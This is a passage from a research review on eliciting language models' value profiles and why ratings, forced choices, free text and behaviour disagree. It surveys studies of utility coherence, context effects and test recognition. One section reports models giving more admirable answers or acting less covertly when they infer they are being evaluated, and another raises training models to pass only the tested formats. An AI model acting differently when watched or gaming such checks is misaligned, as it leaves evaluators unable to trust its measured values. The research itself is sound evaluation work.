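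An agent's actions can also misrepresent the information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that agents in text-based grid worlds often represented the state of the world and the value of possible moves more reliably than their behaviour suggested. By the same reasoning, an agent that leaks a customer's address may have lost track of which file was private, and its action log would look the same as that of an agent that puts little weight on privacy.

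Most people who commission a profile want to know what the model will do in some setting, rather than what its true values are, as the objection assumes. Some methods are better than others for that purpose. A bank that wants to know whether an agent discloses account details can count the disclosures in realistic trial runs. The count may be noisy or too small, but it measures what the bank cares about, and a questionnaire is useful to the bank only if it predicts that count.

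A behavioural test predicts better than a rating scale when it closely resembles the intended use, not simply because it measures behaviour. The common-pool game is a better guide than a rating scale to how an agent will share a limited computing budget with other agents. But the game may be no better than the rating scale at predicting whether the same agent will tell a patient an unwelcome truth. Before trusting either for that purpose, an evaluator would have to collect conversations with patients, or convincing imitations of them.

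## Why a model's answers may differ by method

Suppose a model puts honesty ahead of care in forced choices, but its free answers to the same dilemmas show more care than honesty. The gap remains after the evaluator repeats both tests, changes the wording and reverses the order of the options. Asking which method is right assumes that the model has a single ranking and that both methods measure it.

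Researchers already disagree about why people's answers differ by method. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that those who study preference reversals usually conclude that people have no stable preferences, whereas those who compare single choices with lists of choices conclude that one of the methods is biased. A language model's answers have more possible explanations, because developers train it to describe itself, give it roles and test it constantly.

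| Possible explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stable values, but a method is biased | Removing a known bias brings the methods together | The gap remains after the known biases are gone |
| The model constructs a preference as it answers | The ranking follows whichever feature the question emphasises | One ranking predicts new answers in several formats |
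| The methods ask different questions | The gap closes when the questions match | The gap remains with the same situation, options and answer scale |
| The values belong to a role or context | Answers are stable within a context but differ between contexts | The methods differ by as much when the context is the same |
| Training shapes self-description separately from conduct | A change in training moves one and not the other | Both move together |
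| The model takes one method for a test | Answers shift when the same question looks less like a test | The model recognises the test but answers the same way |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Discovered or constructed preferences

When the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people work out their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a list in their heads, and the form of the question affects which considerations they use. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire is the best guide to preferences of this kind.

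In one experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% picked that one. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is an easy reason to defend, whereas people filling in a number weigh lives against money.

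Similarly, when researchers asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer and to put a price on each, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. A model could easily show the same pattern, choosing honesty over convenience whenever it has to pick one, but accepting a little dishonesty in exchange for a small gain in convenience.

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to explain away preference reversals, took the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have coherent preferences but need practice and incentives before their choices reveal them.

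If Plott is right, practice should make the results of different methods converge. It did in Cox and Grether's experiment and in another that Slovic mentions. But those results are hard to interpret because both experiments also penalised inconsistency harshly, which can teach people to be consistent whether or not they had a settled preference beforehand. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, also recalls that when he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis, violations of expected utility theory often persisted despite repeated practice for real money.

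Kahneman objected to Plott explaining only the mistakes. He pointed out that people overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and that they use the same cue when they judge correctly. Similarly, if the price a model puts on privacy changes with the sum mentioned in the question, the model may be relying on that sum even when the price looks sensible.

In letters to Sugden, Kahneman also described an informal way to find out which of two conflicting answers people prefer. Some people who had said they wouldn't replace a lost ticket changed their minds after answering a similar question about lost money. People who answered in the other order said both times that they would buy a ticket. This suggests that buying was closer to what they wanted. But when people saw their conflicting answers about saving lives and losing lives, they were "dumbfounded" and didn't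 stand by either answer.

An evaluator could try this with a model by asking both questions in one conversation, then asking them in the reverse order in a new one. If the model ends up with the same answer either way, it at least has a preference it settles on. If it is only repeating its first answer to stay consistent, its final answer will depend on the order. A model can't carry practice from one fresh conversation to the next, so the nearest substitute is to have it reason for longer before answering.

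### The main evidence for stable values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that language models have stable values. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

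They then fitted a model that treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve. If m is an outcome's average utility and v its variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5, for example, the formula predicts a choice of x about 73% of the time.

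The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three options formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to $10, and the $10 to the kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities also correlated strongly when the language (seven were tested), wording, or option labels changed, and when unrelated computer code came before the question.

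Some models always answered "A", or always "B", to certain questions. When Mazeika and colleagues counted these answers as indifference, the utilities predicted the models' other choices better. The models may therefore answer this way when they have no clear preference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from forced choices, so it can't show whether another method would produce the same ranking. Choices without cycles always fit some ranking, whatever produced them. For example, a model that always picked the longer description would never form a cycle. Its choices would stay the same if the options were relabeled or reversed, and mostly the same if they were translated.

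Two methods can also conflict even when the answers from each fit a consistent utility function. In the earlier example of a preference reversal, a person gave probability slightly more weight when choosing than when pricing. Either weighting ranks any number of such bets without contradiction, but the one used for choosing puts the P-bet first and the one used for pricing puts the $-bet first.

Mazeika and colleagues compared forced choices with free text in one test. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility according to its forced choices. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing among many paintings, so the two methods partly agree. They still disagreed about the top choice in up to 40% of cases.

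Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's forced choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright. They regard the choices as evidence of hidden values. The choices alone can't establish that, because the denial is also an answer to a question about values.

### A harder test of coherence

Anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle in *Incoherent Values?* to test whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had found extend to new cases. They took 146 of the original statements and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent. People revised 35 of the resulting sets of seven, and checks with GPT-5.5 then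 reduced the total to 100 sets.

Each version competed against each of 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve counts as fully ordered if it never falls. A curve with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% is not fully ordered, because the fifth version wins slightly less often than the fourth.

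| Model | Fully ordered curves, reasoning off | Fully ordered curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across all 16 configurations, the average was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they had understood the ladders. But they contradicted themselves by preferring one version to another and then choosing it less often when each was paired with the same alternative.

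Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent. Plott's hypothesis would predict this if reasoning does for a model what practice does for a person. The other models give the idea less support, since Claude and Nemotron improved only slightly and GLM got worse. Size didn't consistently help either. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full-size model at both settings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that coherence grows with scale.

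The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Each curve has six steps and fails if even one goes the wrong way. If these errors were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean about 8% of steps went the wrong way. The steps are also small by design, while a random triple from the 500 outcomes will usually include outcomes that are easy to rank.

The score is also too generous because it counts flat curves as fully ordered. If a model prefers the end of world poverty to any generator, all seven win rates are zero, so the curve qualifies even though it gives no information about generators. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude's curves were fully ordered but only 58.0% had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% were fully ordered without a significant trend.

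Ajayi and colleagues found far more contradictions about personal freedom than about life and species. They suggest that models reproduce real moral disagreements from their training data. This is plausible, but the two categories contain only three and four ladders, so choosing different ladders could easily change the result.

All these contradictions arise within one format, so some of the disagreement between forced choices and another method may come from inconsistency among the forced choices themselves.

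### Different questions and different contexts

Two methods may also give different results because they use different questions, as a rating and a forced choice can. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to pick one of two options.

Differences between questions are easy to overuse as an explanation, because any two questions differ somehow. To test the explanation, an evaluator has to say in advance which difference matters, then remove it. One way is to put all the answers on the same scale. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model how many times out of 100 it would take an action in a given situation, and use the same format to ask how often it would put one value before another. If two profiles still conflict when the situation, options and scale all match, the questions probably aren't the reason.

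The surrounding task has to match as well. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairs of options in five contexts. The models answered either a plain question or one that came up while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and they could reason within that context before choosing. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

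In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether preferences differed between each pair of contexts, and the difference was significant in 37% of these tests. They also checked how much Llama 3.3 70B's preferences varied for less interesting reasons.

| What changed for Llama 3.3 70B | Tests with a significant difference |
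|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A profile that survives the usual rewording checks can therefore still depend on context. But some of the effect has little to do with values, since context also changed the models' answers about democracy and life expectancy, which are largely factual. It changed those answers in 31% of tests, compared with 40% for matters of taste. The factual changes were also smaller. The gap in average rank between the Global North and the Global South (roughly, richer and poorer countries) varied by 0.4 places on the factual traits and 1.9 on the others.

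Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, as expected for a list with outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

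The strength of preference was even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues divided the utility of one outcome by that of another to get a rough exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio compares the extremes of five measurements, so noise alone would push it above 1. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. A single figure for how much money a model would trade for a life still means little if it can change that much when the model is writing something else.

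It isn't clear whether the model's values change with context. When it writes a Reddit post, it may only be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. Asking a plain question doesn't avoid the problem, because a plain question is also a context. In the utility experiment, it produced the second most unusual results, after Reddit posts.

Other research suggests the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. Some of its prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), answers to detailed questionnaires matched behaviour in the same session about as well as they do in people. The match did not always hold across contexts.

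Trhlik and colleagues varied the context but kept the method the same, so their results don't show that context explains a particular gap between methods. If a model's ratings and choices conflict just as much when it gives both in the same context, such as while writing a news article, then something other than context is causing the conflict.

### Separate training for self-description and conduct

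Developers train models to talk about themselves in certain ways, which may explain why self-reports predict behaviour so poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models given this training described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than base models did, but did not act accordingly. Contreras likewise suspects that training makes models consistently describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

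A more direct test is to change a model's internal activity and see how its self-reports and behaviour change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) did this with four models by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to that activity as the model works. The patterns that shifted self-reports of risk-taking were nearly at right angles to those that shifted risky behaviour. The angle alone is weak evidence that the two have separate sources, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. A better test is whether a pattern that changes the self-report also changes the behaviour.

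A model's self-reports can match its behaviour within a session even when they don't match across sessions, which is evidence that the two aren't completely separate. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* proposes that both depend on the model's state at the time, which a new conversation can change.

### When a model takes the question for a test

A questionnaire looks more like a test than a request for help with a difficult email does. If a model gives more admirable answers to prompts that look like tests, that alone will make its ratings differ from its free text. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier research in which several families of models shifted towards socially desirable answers on a standard personality questionnaire once they could infer that they were being evaluated.

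A question's format can also encourage a model to describe itself favourably. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found a large bias towards such answers when nine models responded on rating scales. Asking the models to choose between equally desirable statements substantially reduced the bias and still largely recovered the intended personality profiles. This supports the view that a biased method can distort a stable pattern. It doesn't show why the bias arises, since a model could have learned to describe itself favourably whether or not it recognises a test.

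The experiments reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) give mixed evidence about other kinds of behaviour. By adding or removing reasoning about being tested, Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model acted covertly. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in open-weight reasoning models, the answers changed little or not at all. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, though this is only a correlation.

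Results may differ between methods partly because they reflect different abilities in the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A model may therefore spot every questionnaire and still answer normally. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The decision was cautious, but recognition alone doesn't prove that the results were wrong.

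Researchers also have difficulty telling when a model has recognised a test. The judging instructions in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separate replies that mention a possible test from replies that change because of it, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Researchers can instead look for signs in the model's internal activity by comparing its activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on ordinary prompts. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that different choices of prompts rank models differently, so measures of test awareness also depend on the method used.

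A good comparison between evaluation and deployment needs examples of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took its examples from records of the UK AI Security Institute's own work with Claude Code. It notes that an evaluation can still be a fair guide when the model suspects a test. If the task itself causes the suspicion and users set the same task, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment. This reasoning doesn't apply to a multiple-choice question about honesty and privacy, because users rarely ask one.

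Most of this research concerns personality or safety behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of how test awareness might affect the way a model ranks honesty, privacy and care. Researchers could test this directly by presenting the same value conflicts in a questionnaire and in ordinary requests, then checking whether the ranking changes only for models that can distinguish the two formats.

### What to check when two profiles conflict

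The cheapest checks come first, partly because the problems they catch can look like the ones further down.

1. Confirm that both profiles cover the same model version, with the same background instructions and the same definitions of the values.
2. Repeat each method with different wordings and option orders. If the gap is no larger than the variation within each method, collect more data before trying to explain it.
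3. Ask both sets of questions about the same situations and options, and let the model answer "it depends". If the gap closes, the original methods were asking different things.
4. Run both methods in the context where the model will work, and in at least one other. If the methods agree within each context, report a separate profile for each.
5. Remove the biases that each method is known to have, for example by pairing options that sound equally admirable or by taking sums of money out of the question.
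6. Turn some of the questions into ordinary requests and see whether the answers move. If they do, give more weight to the version that users would really send.
7. Compare both profiles with what the model does in the intended task. If only the self-description fails to predict it, use the other profile.
8. If the gap is still there, change which consideration the questions emphasise. If the ranking follows the emphasis, the model probably has no settled order for those values, and the profile should leave them unranked.

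## Whether agreement across methods should be required

Explaining why two profiles of a model disagree takes time, and someone may have to decide whether to rely on either before the explanation is found. Under a strict rule, they would rely on a profile only if different methods produced the same one.

### The case for the strict rule

Most profiles describe a model's values without mentioning a question format, as in "This model puts honesty ahead of privacy." If that order reverses when the evaluator switches from ratings to forced choices, the results support only two narrower claims, one about how the model rates values and one about how it chooses between them.

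Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how large this problem can be. Earlier studies of models' preferences had reached conflicting conclusions, but they differed in their models, outcomes and methods all at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Hung put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models by five methods, five times each. The outcomes concerned the models' own treatment, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. The methods were:

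- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
- an offer of points for accepting an outcome at rising intensity, expressed in numbers, to find where the model gives up the points
- the same offer with the intensity expressed in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another

Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, which left five for the main analysis. Hung measured how each model's ranking of the outcomes differed from the others'. Only 12.4% of that variation stayed the same across methods, and the other 87.6% changed. Noise explains part of the change, because in 200 simulations with no method effect, the share that changed still averaged 27.8%, though it never exceeded 44.2%.

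Hung's variances also show how many methods a dependable profile would need. With k methods and five repeats of each, the reliability of the differences between models is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/k + 0.3279/(5k)).

The three numbers are, in order, the variance that persists across methods, the variance that changes with the method, and the noise between repeats. Five methods give a reliability of 0.35. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods. Increasing the repeats from five to ten raises reliability only from 0.35 to 0.38.

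These figures are too pessimistic for someone who wants to know one model's own priorities rather than how it differs from other models. The five models had a good deal in common, and what they share is also part of each model's profile. Including it, along with the shifts that each method causes in all the models alike, gives a reliability of about 0.65 with five methods. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 methods.

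Reliability also varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight, but Hung found no stable difference between models for four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights and loss of memory between conversations. Such results could affect decisions, since Anthropic has committed to interviewing models before it retires them and publishing their answers. Hung concludes that researchers should name the method behind any claim about a model's preference and replicate the claim with other methods before anyone acts on it.

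This is good evidence for the strict rule, but it comes from a narrow area. Models may have less settled preferences about their own treatment than about honesty or privacy, which come up much more often in ordinary use.

### Objections to the rule

Ratings and forced choices may measure different things, so it would be unreasonable to require every pair of methods to agree. Agreement between these two is still needed for a profile presented as a description of a model's priorities in general, because that description covers what both methods measure. An evaluator who thinks that ratings show what a model approves of, and choices show what it puts first, can publish the two results separately, labeled as approval and priority.

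Agreement can also come from a bias that two methods share, so it is weak evidence unless the methods are independent. For this reason, Contreras used human ratings as the main criterion and treated ratings by language models as secondary. Agreement is therefore not enough to establish a general claim, but disagreement still counts against one.

Two methods that use nearly the same question should count as one, because they can share a bias. In Hung's study, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of those choices, and the numerical and verbal versions of the points offer correlated at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the numerical version and at −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative figure could reflect a scoring error in the verbal version, which Hung could not completely rule out. An evaluator who had used only forced choices and predictions would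 have reported almost perfect agreement.

More worryingly, developers might train models to pass a test of agreement. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) already investigates whether training can make a model answer more consistently across multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of a small Llama model on investment choices, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to avoid it. Both copies came close to their targets on new choices. They also largely stopped favouring one position when the two options were identical, scoring about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no favouritism, compared with 0.84 for the original model. Two models with quite different attitudes to risk can therefore do equally well on the same test of consistency.

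If training changes both a model's conduct and its answers in every format, its values have changed in the sense that matters here, and a profile should report the new values. The danger is training that affects only the tested formats. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some methods secret and including ordinary work that doesn't look like a test.

Some users don't need a general profile of a model's values. A charity that wants a model only to choose between grant proposals may learn enough from a few hundred such choices, whatever the model says in a questionnaire. Agreement across methods shouldn't be required for a claim that narrow. But the result describes only how the model chooses between grants, and anyone who quotes it as "the model's values" is making a general claim.

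Finally, the rule would exclude most measures of people's attitude to risk, including some useful ones. The survey questions in the Dutch study by Bokern and colleagues agreed poorly with paid tasks but were related to most of the behaviour in the study. They therefore deserve some trust, as would a value profile with the same record, but few profiles have one. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which models' measured values correlated at less than 0.3 with their choices in donation tasks.

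Didenko and colleagues also describe a similar dispute among researchers who compare values across countries, over whether a questionnaire must work the same way everywhere before its scores can be compared. Christian Welzel, who created the index behind GYROval's emancipation scale, considers this requirement, called strict invariance, too demanding. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sokolov's analysis found that only one part of Welzel's index, the "pro-choice" items, is equivalent across countries. That suggests a compromise in which researchers keep the comparisons that use equivalent items and drop the rest.

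Some results would meet a requirement that methods agree. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 situations and choose one of three ways of handling their emotions. When the model rated each strategy from 1 to 5 instead, every significant relationship between a personality trait and a strategy kept its direction. For example, more conscientious characters were still less inclined to show what they really felt. Clear instructions about each character may have made agreement easier to achieve than it would be for a model's default values.

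### Which kinds of agreement to expect

Much of the argument about strictly requiring agreement across methods comes from treating all disagreements alike. Agreement between answers to two wordings of a question is a much more basic requirement than agreement between a questionnaire and the system's behavior over a week of work.

| When the results should agree | Examples | What a failure means |
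|---|---|---|
| Always | Exact repeats, reversed options, paraphrases | The answer depends on something irrelevant |
| If one utility function lies behind both answers | Choices and prices, or choices with and without a plainly worse extra option | The model has no single scale of value for these options, or a method is biased |
| Unknown until someone checks | Ratings and actions, or general principles and specific cases | One result can't stand in for the other |

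Option order and paraphrase belong in the first row because neither should matter on any sensible account of values. Models often fail this requirement. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models pairs of identical portfolios, and the models' scores for treating the two positions equally ranged from 0 to 0.84. Favoring one position did no harm here because the portfolios were identical, but it could decide a close comparison between two values.

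Translation nearly belongs in the first row too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the English and Chinese versions of a values questionnaire gave almost the same profile for each of ten models, with correlations of at least 0.954. Individual comparisons can be less stable. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave four Claude models 18 choices between values in Korean and English, and each model reversed two to five of them. A user's language can also be a legitimate clue to what the user wants, so an evaluator should report such changes without automatically treating them as errors.

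An assigned persona differs from a paraphrase or translation because it gives a model a reason to answer differently. A model told to act as a cautious accountant, for example, would be less useful if it ignored the instruction. Sakhawat and colleagues nevertheless list all three as things that can reveal a model's instability.

Choices and prices should agree if the same utilities determine both. Under the standard economic model of choice, which Buchanan and Foster apply to language models, the odds of choosing one option over another should also stay the same when the evaluator adds a third that is plainly worse. On their measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, the 12 models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The extra option mostly affected the strength of a preference, so a profile that only ranks values can remain valid when a model fails this test, but one in which honesty is worth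 twice as much as privacy can't.

Neither logic nor economics guarantees that a model's ratings will match its actions. When they don't match, nobody should use the ratings to predict the actions, but it would be wrong to throw out both measurements, because a mismatch doesn't show that either is faulty.

### What coherent answers can establish

Alexander and Kling show how much an evaluator can learn with no correct answer to check against. They borrow a framework from stated-preference economics, which uses surveys to value things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean rivers. Economists in this field have long had to judge survey answers without knowing the true value.

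| Concept | Question about a language model | In Alexander and Kling's study |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task ask what it claims to ask, or could the model be recalling a published study? | The original survey text, without the published name of its water-quality scale |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter, in the right direction? | Tests of price, scope and income |
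| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods lead to the same conclusion? | Two formulas, two question formats and a comparison with people |
| Criterion validity | Does the model act as it says? | Not tested |
| Reliability | Are results stable across repeats and model versions? | Ten draws per question |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? | Not tested |
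| Consequentiality | Does the model behave differently when it believes the stakes are real? | Not tested |

The survey came from Vossler and colleagues' 2023 study of households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Respondents choose whether to support a policy that would improve water quality in return for a yearly tax over five years. Alexander and Kling gave the survey to six models, each acting as adviser to a household of four. They combined three levels of improvement with three areas: the household's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, and a region about 25 times larger that contains the home. They tested each of the nine policies at ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year and three household incomes. Ten draws per model for each combination produced 16,200 votes, only two of which were unusable.

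Alexander and Kling took a policy's value to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes, then checked three predictions.

The first was that support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test, voting yes in all 600 draws in the first round, at an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lowered their support as the tax rose for the distant watershed but approved almost any tax for their own. At $3,000, support fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models.

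The second prediction was that a policy should be worth at least as much as a smaller policy it contains. The models almost always valued a larger improvement in water quality at least as highly as a smaller one, and the single exception could have been due to chance. In all 33 usable comparisons, they also valued the distant watershed less than the local one. In five of eight comparisons, however, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the larger region less than the local watershed, even though the region contains it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

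The third test was that richer households should be willing to pay more. In 69 comparisons, willingness to pay never fell as income rose, but this test was fairly easy to pass. At an income of $200,000, support often stayed above half even at the highest tax, which left the true value unknown.

The largest contradiction appeared when the question format changed. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. Yet in the referendum, Haiku advised a household with less money to pay $3,000 every time. Haiku's answers in the earlier round were also 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

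The order of the answers could explain part of this. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", so a model that favoured the second option would have approved every tax. Alexander and Kling plan to reverse the order. If the contradiction then disappears, the cause was a fault in the referendum, and Haiku's stated maximums may be more meaningful than its votes.

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every theoretical test that could be scored, but their values were much higher than people's. The table gives estimates for the smallest change, an improvement of one level everywhere, at a household income of $75,000.

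| Estimated value per year | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. A 10% rise in income also increased the models' values by roughly 10 to 22%, while studies of people usually find an increase well below 10%.

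The human figures aren't necessarily correct either. They come from a survey about hypothetical taxes, in which respondents valued the full region slightly less than the local watershed, although the difference is within the margin of error. The two newest models were at least as coherent as the respondents on the test of scope. But that coherence doesn't settle whether a household should vote for a $1,000 tax for the local watershed, which both models would usually recommend and the average respondent would reject.

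Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by following a rule of thumb. Suppose it always recommends paying up to 2% of income for a policy that covers the home and up to 1% for one that doesn't. A household with an income of $75,000 would pay up to $1,500 or $750, and one with $35,000 would pay up to $700 or $350. Support falls with price, rises with income and never drops when the policy covers more, so the model passes every test even though its rule includes nothing about the water. A model that used 4% and 2% would also pass, but its dollar values would be twice as high.

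Coherence is therefore necessary for trusting these answers, but it doesn't show that they are correct. The same is true of a value profile. If a model consistently puts honesty first in every format, its priority is stable, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right one for the job. Sonnet 5 and Terra never answered the question about a maximum tax, so nobody knows whether they would have contradicted their votes as Haiku did.

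### Keeping what the evidence supports

An evaluator can trust parts of a profile without trusting all of it. Chetvergov and colleagues report each method's results separately and set conditions for any claim that connects the methods. Each of their four collections of situations must provide usable answers for at least 80% of cases and at least 80 situations. The result must also be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, point the same way in at least three collections, and keep its direction when they leave out any one of the four.

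The ten configurations whose ratings reliably predicted their choices met these conditions. None met them for the claim that ratings and free text express the same values, partly because the main scorer labelled too few of the free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treat that relationship as unmeasured rather than absent. The drawback of separate reporting is that a reader who has to make a decision may get three rankings and no advice on which to use.

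In a 2014 experiment on attitudes to risk, the economists Loomes and Pogrebna compared a list of choices, a ranking of gambles and the division of a budget, and most people's answers varied a good deal between the three. In a summary of the experiment, they recommend choosing a procedure as similar as possible to the decision of interest. Ideally, researchers should also ask several different questions or use at least two procedures, to see how much the estimate changes.

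Loomes and Pogrebna also warn against picking the method with the most consistent answers. People who are unsure what they want may adopt a simple rule that works in one task. The rule makes them look decisive in that task but predicts little about their answers in others.

For a general profile, there may be no single decision to match. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009) proposes a rule for such cases. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to judge what is better for people whose choices change with irrelevant circumstances, such as a default option or the order of a list. Under their rule, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where choices conflict, the options stay unranked, and the analyst has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

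Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons besides caution to use this rule. First, they prove that any rule that ranks more options will sometimes overrule what the person chose. Second, they prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, provided that the data include choices from sets of three or more options as well as pairs. For example, suppose a model chooses honesty over privacy, privacy over care, and care over honesty. From these pairs alone, the rule produces a circle. If the model then picks honesty from all three, it has chosen honesty when care was available, so the rule no longer ranks care above honesty and the circle is broken.

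To apply the rule to a value profile, an evaluator can treat each elicitation method as a circumstance and keep only the comparisons on which all methods agree. This stretches the original idea, which was about choices, to cover ratings. The results for the earlier four-value example are below.

| Comparison | Ratings | Choices | Free text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty or privacy | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty |
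| Honesty or care | Honesty | Honesty | Care | Undecided |
| Honesty or autonomy | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty |
| Privacy or care | Privacy | Care | Care | Undecided |
| Privacy or autonomy | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Care or autonomy | Care | Care | Care | Care |

The methods agree on four of the six comparisons. Honesty ranks above privacy, and all three other values rank above autonomy. The methods disagree about how care ranks against honesty and privacy, so those two comparisons remain undecided. Averaging the ranks would have hidden this disagreement by producing a complete order of honesty, care, privacy and autonomy. Leaving the two comparisons undecided doesn't mean the model ranks the values equally, since its priority may depend on the situation.

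Three random rankings would agree on a given pair one time in four, or on an average of 1.5 of the six pairs, so agreement on four is a reasonably good result. With five methods, chance agreement would fall to one pair in 16. Agreement among more methods is therefore less likely to be due to chance, but each added method can only shrink the set of comparisons on which they all agree.

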